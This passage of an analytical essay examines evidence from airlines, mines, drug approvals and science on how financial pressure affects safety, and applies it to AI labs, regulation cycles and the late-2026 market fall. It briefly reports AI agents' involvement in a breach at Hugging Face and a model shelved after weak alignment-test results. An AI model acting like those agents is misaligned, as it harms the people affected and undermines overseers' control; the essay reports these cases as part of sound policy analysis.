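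Rose found the clearest link between profits and safety at smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2–3% fewer accidents. She found no clear effect at the largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely. Her data included too few accidents to establish that large and small airlines differed, but her data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 showed a clear difference. This suggests that a large company may be able to have a bad financial year without becoming more dangerous.

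### Companies close to a profit target

A company with plenty of money can still be under intense pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. In early 2005 eBay's shares fell 22% after its quarterly profit was one cent per share below forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, reasoned that a company that only just meets its forecast is more likely to have strained to do so than one that beats it easily or misses it. Using about 35,000 annual workplace records from 868 firms, they compared injuries at companies that only just met their forecasts with injuries at other companies.

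Companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the economists' summary of their own study. The extra injuries were associated with cuts in optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and with higher output per worker, which suggests people were working faster or longer.

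Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that barely met them. If the cause were a busy year raising both profits and injuries, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had at least as many. This is good evidence that the forecast matters as a target, though it can't show what any particular manager decided.

The link was weaker in three settings where others made employers face the consequences of an injury sooner: industries with strong unions, states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

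Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak. Managers at these companies were more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Anthropic's listing exposes it to both influences, because the same analysts will ask about its accidents and forecast its quarterly profits.

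Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a similar pattern in a 2013 study of 133 US airlines. It covered 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting a plane. BYU reported that the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its profit goal. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from the goal, in either direction, the risk was 7% lower. The pattern held when Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents. He doubts that anyone consciously trades safety for profit, but thinks people take risks without noticing when they are trying to reach a goal.

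Madsen's result is hard to reconcile with Rose's. Rose found that airlines became less safe as their profits fell, whereas Madsen found that airlines far below their profit goals were among the safest. The studies cover different decades, and Rose tested for a steady rise or fall, so she could have missed a peak in the middle. If most of her airlines were usually above their goals, falling profits would have brought them closer to the point of greatest danger, and both results could be right. Otherwise, the evidence that low profits make airlines less safe is weaker than Rose's study alone suggests.

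### Mines when metal prices rise

If a shortage of money causes injuries, a boom ought to prevent them. Yet national statistics show workplace injuries rising in good times. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain the contradiction with a model of a mine that sells its output, q, at a price, p. The number of accidents, A, depends on how much the mine produces, how much safety training it gives (T) and how much safety equipment it has (E). Training takes workers away from production, whereas equipment mainly costs money. When the price rises, accidents change by:

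dA/dp = (A_q + A_T × T′) × dq/dp + A_E × dE/dp

A_q is the number of accidents that an extra unit of output adds. A_T and A_E are negative because training and equipment prevent accidents, and T′ is negative because more output leaves less time for training. The part of the equation before the A_E term is therefore positive. A higher price makes each hour of production more valuable, so the mine digs more and trains less. The A_E term is negative because a richer mine can finance equipment more cheaply. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

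Metal mines suit the question because they sell their metal at world prices that no single American mine can influence. For example, the price of uranium may jump because of politics in Kazakhstan. Charles and colleagues collected prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 and compared them with the injury reports that every US mine must file each quarter.

A 1% rise in a metal's price led the mines producing it to increase working hours by 0.33% in the next quarter. Injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations on routine visits. If the same relation held for large changes, a doubling of the price would raise injuries per worker by about 11%. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also increased. Injuries also rose among experienced miners, so new recruits explain only part of the increase.

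To isolate the effect of extra cash, the economists looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. When the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more cash to spend on both, but an hour of digging for gold is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals from a company's other mines reduced a mine's injury rate by 0.021%, so extra cash did make miners safer, as Cohn and Wardlaw's results would predict. But a 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal increased its injury rate by more than five times as much.

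That ratio probably understates the value of money, since a parent company may pass on only part of its gains. Still, Charles and colleagues found that mines with sister mines, which should be able to get cash more easily, reacted about twice as strongly to their own metal's price as stand-alone mines, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. This fits the idea that extra income does little for safety at a mine that already has enough money, but doesn't reduce the temptation to keep digging.

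The mining study is also evidence that companies can hurry for reasons other than rivalry. A mine can sell everything it digs at the world price, so it doesn't lose customers when a neighbour digs faster. High prices were still enough to make mines less safe.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

In all these studies, time pressure is mixed with other factors. American drug regulation provides a more direct test. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA, and the agency promises to review their applications by fixed dates. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that in 1997 Congress shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months and kept the six-month target for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.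 The FDA therefore got more money and less time at the same time, as a lab's safety team may in a boom.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines came in, many approvals fell just before them. The team then checked which drugs later ran into trouble, such as withdrawal from the market or changes to their safety labels. MM+M, a trade magazine, reported the figures from the study as it first appeared in 2008:

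| Time of approval | Drugs approved since 1993 | Share with serious safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| In the last two months before the deadline | 97 | 14% |
| At any other time | 216 | 3% |

FDA officials disputed some of the data, and Carpenter's team corrected it but stood by the conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

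A nearly fivefold difference is much larger than anything in the injury studies, but haste may not explain all of it. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early, while difficult ones are more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives and might have caused more harm even after a longer review. The percentages also come from small numbers of troubled drugs, about 14 in one group and six or seven in the other. If four of those 14 had been in the other group, the ratio would have fallen to little more than two.

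Carpenter was also cautious about the cause, telling the Harvard Gazette (2008) only that approving drugs right up against the deadline "might lead to unintended consequences". His team suggested treating the deadlines less strictly and hiring more reviewers, which would require money.

FDA reviewers can also refuse to approve a drug if they run out of time, whereas an AI lab can release its model whether or not outside testers have finished. The FDA's target is a maximum time for review, while the European benchmark for AI testing is meant as a minimum, and evaluation windows have often fallen short of it.

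### Scientists racing to publish

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and have no shareholders to please. The first to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a scientist who spends another month improving the result risks losing that credit to a competitor.

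Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each protein structure on standard measures of quality, such as how well it fits the experimental data. They predicted how important each structure would be from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. The most promising proteins attracted the most teams, and those teams rushed, finishing sooner and producing lower-quality structures.

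The economists checked whether important proteins are just harder to map. They looked at structures from large research consortia, whose scientists had less to gain from being first, and found a weaker link between a protein's importance and poor quality. This is strong evidence that competition for credit caused at least part of the problem.

Hill and Stein's study supports the view that rivalry can make people hurry without an investment boom. But a poor protein structure rarely hurts anyone, and another team can redo it. The study measured the quality of finished work, so it is a better comparison for rushed model evaluations than for accidents.

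### Which of these pressures AI labs face

The studies all find that pressure can make work less safe or less careful, but the leading AI labs face some kinds of pressure more than others.

| Pressure | Evidence | Position of the leading AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | Cohn and Wardlaw; Rose | Anthropic had $237.2 billion in cash after its listing |
| A profit target within reach | Caskey and Ozel; Madsen | New for Anthropic, which now reports to public shareholders |
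| High demand | Charles and colleagues | Anthropic's customers want more computing power than it can supply |
| A deadline | Carpenter and colleagues | Labs set their own release dates and can move them |
| A race | Hill and Stein | Strong, with leading American labs often only a month or so apart |

The mining study is the closest match for a frontier lab in a boom, which has cash to spare but finds that each week it delays a product costs more than it did a year earlier. If labs behave like mines, investment will improve the parts of safety practice that money can buy, such as security equipment and computing power for safety research, while demand cuts into the parts that take time. The evidence on scarce money applies better to small safety companies, such as start-ups funded in hot markets, which fail more often.

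The comparison with mines has limits. A mine may have to dig in more dangerous ground to expand, so extra output adds risk almost automatically. An AI lab that serves twice as many customers with the same model doesn't necessarily double the danger, and it may find faults sooner. The danger grows more when the lab rushes out a new model that nobody understands well.

Another difference is that many of the people an AI system could harm have no contract with the lab and no union to bargain for them. An injury to a miner costs the employer money through higher wages, insurance and lost work. Caskey and Ozel found less harm from profit targets where unions, compensation rules or government customers made injuries more costly. Financial pressure could therefore affect AI safety more than workplace safety. But lawmakers could copy at least two of those protections by making labs pay for damage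 and barring careless labs from government contracts.

Serious AI accidents are also too rare for this kind of research. If financial pressure raised the accident rate by 12%, as profit targets seem to do for injuries, researchers would need about 2,450 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That total assumes equal amounts of activity in the pressured and unpressured groups. For a 50% increase, they would need about 200. Rose's estimates for fatal accidents were imprecise even with 30 years of airline records, in which the average airline had a fatal accident about once every six years.

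Nobody knows whether pressure raises the chance of a catastrophe by the same proportion as it raises the number of minor workplace injuries. If it did, a 1% yearly chance of disaster would become 1.12%. That increase would be small for an ordinary business risk, but serious if the disaster could kill millions of people.

Researchers could count minor incidents instead, but those counts depend on how well incidents are detected and reported. Rose warned that a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. In her data, international flights seemed to have only 1–5% of the incidents expected on domestic flights, probably in part because regulators heard less about what happened abroad. A lab that barely monitors its agents would look similarly safe. Labs also replace AI models quickly, possibly before their faults come to light, whereas drugs stay on sale long enough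 for patterns of harm to emerge.

The mining study by Charles and colleagues suggests a better measure, the number of safety violations found in routine inspections. Violations are far more common than deaths, and routine inspections take place whether or not anything has gone wrong. Inspectors could similarly visit every AI lab on a fixed schedule and record which of its promised tests the lab had shortened or skipped. A few years of these records would show whether labs skip more tests when demand is high.

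## What happens to safety when investment falls

Frontier labs have raised money easily for most of the time since ChatGPT's release, so there is little direct evidence of how they would treat safety if they couldn't. Some people think a bust would slow AI development, drive out weaker competitors and leave the survivors less able to resist regulation. Others think it would leave labs with debts and falling income, leading managers to cut safety staff, release models early for revenue, or sell the company to a less careful owner.

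### How a bust could work in either direction

NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) predicts that many smaller AI companies will fail in 2027 and that perhaps only a handful will survive. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a bust that reduced the number of fully hostile teams from five to three would lower the average chance of disaster from 83% to 75%. This modest gain depends on which labs drop out, and those that run out of money first may not be the reckless ones.

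A bust could also make the surviving firms hurry, as the earlier example of two competing firms shows. Each firm's effort on speed is (V + F)/(3L), where V is the prize, F is the loser's bills and L is the firm's own loss from an accident. A bust lowers V, but the firm still has to pay the bills in F that it committed to during the boom.

| Situation | V | F | L | Effort on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
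| Before the bust | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | One half |
| The prize halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | One third |
| The prize and the possible loss both halve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Two thirds |

With these figures, the bust makes the firms more careful only if the possible loss, L, falls by less than a third. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so a collapse in its value could easily reduce L by more than that.

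The temptation to rush is greatest for a company that may not be able to pay its debts. Suppose a lab owes $100 billion. If it tests its next model properly, the company will be worth $90 billion. If it rushes, there is an even chance that it will be worth $150 billion or, after an accident, $20 billion. Rushing is worse on average ($85 billion), but lenders are repaid before shareholders get anything. Careful testing therefore leaves the shareholders with nothing, while rushing gives them an even chance of $50 billion. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The lenders would prefer caution, because rushing cuts their expected repayment from $90 billion to $60 billion, but they may not understand the danger or be able to intervene in time.

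If an AI developer goes bankrupt, its remaining assets are sold, including its models. American bankruptcy courts generally look for the sale that recovers the most for creditors, and the highest bidder for a frontier model may have no safety framework.

### Perez on what follows a crash

The best-known argument that a crash can bring some good comes from Carlota Perez, a historian of technology and finance. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) summarised her theory that there have been five great technological revolutions since the late 18th century, including the railways, mass production and, from the 1970s, information technology. She regards AI as an extension of the information technology revolution.

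Each revolution takes 50 to 60 years and has two phases, according to Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026). In the installation phase, speculative money funds the infrastructure and creates bubbles and inequality. A financial crash and a political crisis then push governments to regulate, and investors turn to practical uses. In the deployment phase, the technology spreads through the whole economy and growth is steadier. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," Perez said.

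She doesn't think the better phase arrives automatically. Earlier generations had to build institutions, such as antitrust agencies to restrain powerful companies and welfare states to help people who lost their jobs. She also fears that a crash now could cause "gigantic instability", because global debt is more than three times the world's yearly output.

The theory's main weakness is its timing. Perez's book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point of the computer revolution. Stratechery reported that she later counted the recession of 2008–09 as part of the same turning point, and in 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s, with the golden age still to come. If a turning point can last more than two decades, almost any crash can be counted as part of it. A revolution that began in the 1970s and takes 50 to 60 years should also be near its end.

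Technical safety has sometimes followed a different timetable from the institutions she mentions, which dealt with monopoly and unemployment. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, but Parliament did not make continuous brakes and modern signalling compulsory on passenger lines until 1889, when a collision at Armagh killed 80 people and prompted it to act within three months.

### Dagher on rules that loosen and tighten

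In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, examined whether laws and supervision became looser or stricter at each stage of ten financial booms and busts. He found that governments usually relaxed the rules as prices rose, often in the five years before the crash, and reformed them afterwards.

| Boom | What happened on the way up | What happened after the crash |
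|---|---|---|
| South Sea Bubble, 1720 | Parliament let the South Sea Company set its own terms for swapping government debt for shares | Parliament confiscated directors' profits and later restricted short selling and options |
| Britain, 1825 | Parliament repealed limits on forming companies | Parliament allowed bigger, better-funded banks outside London |
| United States, 1920s | Congress encouraged farm mortgages, and bank supervision weakened | Congress passed financial laws that lasted for decades |
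| Japan, South Korea and Ireland (three booms) | Informal arrangements replaced close supervision | Governments overhauled supervision |
| Sweden, before its 1990s crisis | The government lifted old banking rules but kept supervision strong | A milder response, including an independent central bank |
| US dot-com boom | The securities regulator's budget stopped growing in real terms | Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the budget rose sharply |
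| United States, 2000s | Staffing at financial regulators fell to about its mid-1980s level | Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and created a consumer protection agency |
| Spain, 2000s | Regional politicians controlled both savings banks and land use | Elected officials had to leave the savings banks' governing bodies |

The first case also shows how rules can serve the companies that ask for them. In June 1720, as its shares soared, the South Sea Company pushed for the Bubble Act to stop smaller companies from competing for investors' money. The Act required new companies to get Parliament's approval, and many of the members who voted on it owned South Sea shares or had taken bribes from the company. The Act helped set off the panic. Parliament kept it for a century, and some historians think it slowed the Industrial Revolution by making capital harder to raise. Members of Parliament with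 stakes in new companies helped repeal it at the height of the next great boom, and banks were failing within months.

Dagher chose only booms that ended in famous crashes, so his study can't show how often governments loosen rules without harm. He also relied largely on historians' accounts, because nobody has a good way to measure how strict regulation is. But the pattern appears under very different governments over three centuries, and figures for American regulators' staff and budgets broadly support it. Sweden's milder cycle suggests that strong institutions can dampen the pattern.

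Elections are one possible cause. Nearly every crash in the study led to a change of government, and the winners usually campaigned for stricter rules. A later paper with the same main title, *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), presents a formal model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters their ability. This can make the rules follow the cycle even when steadier rules would have left everyone better off.

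### Whether finance is a fair guide to AI

Voters demand rules for banks after bank failures because the crash itself is the harm. An AI crash would mainly hurt investors and lenders, so the natural response would be rules about debt and accounting. After the dot-com crash, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, but it did not require anyone to fix insecure software. Microsoft paused writing new code so it could search for flaws because of the Code Red and Nimda worms. The closest AI equivalent to those worms is the Hugging Face breach.

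A fall in share prices could still help safety by weakening the industry's lobbying. In *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech*, the economists Bertoldi and Buti argue that American companies now need European customers more than Europe needs any one company's products, because the companies have to earn a return on what they have spent. They want the European Union to use this advantage to resist pressure to loosen its rules. Their argument is plausible, though Buti ran the European Commission's economics department for 11 years and may be inclined to think well of Europe's position.

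Governments may also protect the industry when it is weak. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his personal conduct, and according to Zvi's *AI #196*, the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to have him reinstated. Officials who worry about China have another reason to be lenient with struggling American labs. If Chinese labs have steadier state support, a bust would narrow the lead that allows the United States to slow down.

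Financial conditions are therefore more useful for predicting when politicians will be willing to regulate than what they will regulate. A crash could make new AI laws easier to pass, but an accident is more likely than a crash to determine whether those laws cover testing.

### What survived earlier AI slumps

AI has been through two long funding slumps, which researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and public funding ended at all but a few British universities. Around the same time, the Pentagon's research agency shifted its funding towards projects with clear military uses. The second slump began in 1987. Companies had bought expensive specialised computers to run expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. They then found that ordinary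 workstations ran these programs just as well and that the rules were costly to maintain.

Cheap research with patient backers fared best in AI's past slumps. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks as a doctoral student in Edinburgh during the first slump, when most of the field had given up on them. During the second, Yann LeCun built a network that could read handwritten digits at Bell Labs, a research lab funded by a telephone company. Today's models descend from this work. Big projects that needed special machines and large teams were more vulnerable.

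If safety research follows the same pattern, theory and experiments on small downloadable models would continue through a bust. Tests of the most capable models would be more at risk, because they require expensive computing, a lab's cooperation and people with recent experience of how models misbehave.

A bust would lower some of the costs of safety work. Labs would bid less for researchers, and idle chips would be cheap to rent. If a nonprofit's grants fell by 40% because its donors held AI shares, while salaries fell by 30%, it could employ about 86% as many people as before. If salaries fell further than its grants, it could employ more people than before.

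The earlier slumps are a poor guide to how much danger would remain after a new one. They followed disappointment with what AI could do, and such weak programs needed few safeguards. The latest fall in share prices has coincided with rapid progress. In November 2026, as Zvi noted, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects AI to keep advancing as the speculation fades, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026). Even if progress stopped, existing models would still work, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a lab dismissed the staff who watch for misuse, it would save money, but misuse would be no less likely.

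### The fall since October 2026

Share prices have fallen much further than investment. Bertoldi and Buti put the Nasdaq's loss between 6 October and 20 November at $8.7 trillion, compared with $5 trillion over 31 months in the dot-com crash, although the earlier loss was larger relative to the economy. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to stop growing once companies have built the data centres they need, but not in 2027 (Martin, 2026). Bertoldi and Buti think companies will have to cut back sooner.

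Investors' pullback has affected OpenAI more than any other leading lab. In late September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). By the end of October, it had lowered the target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It raised $11 billion in early November but was still struggling to close the round in early December (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*). OpenAI expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027, and at that rate $20 billion would last about six months.

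OpenAI's sales have also stalled. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and roughly the same two months later, about 20% below the company's target. Yildirim blamed much of the trouble on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out only in November. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September for safety reasons, which left it without a new flagship model in October. If that contributed to the shortfall, OpenAI's caution reduced its revenue at a bad time.

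On 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue", the present value of its expected future sales. He told them to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and said most projects should take about six months. Long-term safety research would do badly by both standards. But Brockman promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, and told staff to resist business pressures that get in the way of the mission. He also wants to devote more computing power to work that earns money. If that computing power came from training new models, the change would be close to what Daniel Kokotajlo recommends, but it could also come from safety research.

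The memo is the clearest sign so far of financial pressure on a lab's priorities. But the reason Brockman gave was the coming stock-market listing, which would have brought the same scrutiny in a rising market. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman had given safety as his reason for not listing in 2026. He later said that listing now could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. Months earlier, when the company was missing revenue targets, his finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately suggested waiting until 2027.

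The worst reported cut to a safety team came while AI shares were still near their highs. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI divided the catastrophic-risk group's work among senior staff in other teams. The company reportedly linked the change to its planned listing. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

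Put in order, these events don't look much like the result of a bust.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reportedly breaks up its preparedness team | Late July | Streamlining |
| OpenAI rules out listing this year | 12 September | Safety and alignment work |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Weak results in alignment tests |
| **The Nasdaq peaks** | **6 October** | |
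| OpenAI defends firing safety researchers | About 9 October | Alleged breach of trust |
| OpenAI lowers its fundraising target | By 31 October | Investors reduced commitments |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model | 30 November | Safety |
| OpenAI tells staff to put revenue first | 3 December | Preparing to list |

Only the lower fundraising target clearly follows from the fall in the market.

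Releases did not slow down. Zvi's *AI #190* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder came out in the first weeks of the fall. His *AI #195* lists further models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released by 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Labs had been training most of these models for months, so their release dates are weak evidence of how the labs will behave after a long slump.

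Plans for new computing capacity have been disrupted more. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) reported that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused by officials during 2026, and that analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the pipeline credible. Part of the reason is rising borrowing costs and local opposition, with more than 1,000 communities seeking bans or other limits. After the November elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027 capacity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Less capacity could slow the training of new models, as people who welcome a bust hope, but it would also leave safety teams competing with customers for scarcer machines.

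Several other companies have postponed their listings until 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*. This spares them quarterly profit targets, but it also delays disclosure. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances and risks comes from its prospectus, and OpenAI has not published one.

Outside testers have gained access as investment has fallen. Britain's AI Security Institute regained access in October. METR tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to Zvi's *AI #192*, and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside the company. Budgets are harder to judge because most organisations set them a year at a time, so a cut caused by the fall in investment might not show until 2027.

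Sixty days is too short to settle any of this. Anthropic still has plenty of cash, OpenAI is still raising money, and share prices could recover by spring. Laws take even longer. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 28 months after the Nasdaq's peak in 2000, and the Dodd-Frank Act nearly two years after the worst of the 2008 crisis.

### Government action began before the peak

On 29 September 2026, a week before the Nasdaq peaked, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Under Dagher's pattern, a government that had encouraged the boom would still have been loosening rules then. The summer's break-ins explain the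 Accord better than anything in the stock market does.

Other signs of a political shift also came too early for the crash to have caused them. The super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, some of it from Brockman, to oppose AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC received no new donations in the quarter that ended on 30 September. By mid-October, the White House's AI task force had commissioned a report on AI's risks and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. By then, eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, and states normally take months to prepare such a case.

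Expected regulation may have helped cause the fall. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November, two days after Democrats who had promised to regulate technology won the midterm elections. The Standard's *A painful correction* (2026) called the election result the immediate trigger. Central banks had also raised interest rates that week, and Alphabet's forecast for its cloud business had disappointed investors, so the election was probably only part of the cause. The rules that worried investors mostly concerned data centres' use of land, power and water. Such rules can slow construction but don't require anyone to test a model.

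The Accord is also much weaker than the laws that followed earlier crashes, because it is voluntary and companies can leave it. A better test of Dagher's pattern would be whether Congress replaces it with binding rules while AI companies are short of money. Senators called for action in late November, but that doesn't mean Congress will pass a law.

### Preparing for a crash

Some safety advocates argued well before October that they should have proposals ready for a slump, when companies lobby less, voters are less impressed by technology executives, and politicians want to be seen to respond. One proposal is premarket approval, which would require a developer to state what a model is for and have independent auditors check its safety tests before selling it.

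Financial history supports preparing early. In 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers. When Congress wanted to act three years later, it used her idea to create the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei has set out five things he thinks AI legislation should include. If companies are the only ones to offer detailed plans, lawmakers may adopt rules that suit the companies, as Parliament did in 1720.

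Policies to protect AI safety also have to work when labs are short of money. A levy on AI revenue would raise the least during a downturn, when labs are most tempted to cut corners. American nuclear operators have to set money aside for dismantling their reactors, so that a bankrupt owner does not leave the whole bill to the public. Lawmakers could similarly make labs pay in advance for several years of monitoring and outside testing. They could also require anyone who buys a failed lab's models to take on its safety obligations.

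A crash could also discredit people who have warned about AI. If the public decides the technology was mostly hype, warnings that it might escape human control will sound like hype too. Some people in the AI safety community already think their colleagues have been too confident that human-level AI is close, and hope a crash would make them reconsider.

Share prices are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. They can fall because interest rates rise, companies build too much, or cheap competitors force prices down, and none of these makes the models less capable. Cheap competition could make the danger worse, because more people would have powerful models and nobody would earn enough from them to pay for safeguards. Still, many voters will judge the danger by headlines about the market. After a crash, advocates who base their case on test results and on what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging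 Face will find it easier to defend than those who cited trillion-dollar valuations as proof that powerful AI is coming.
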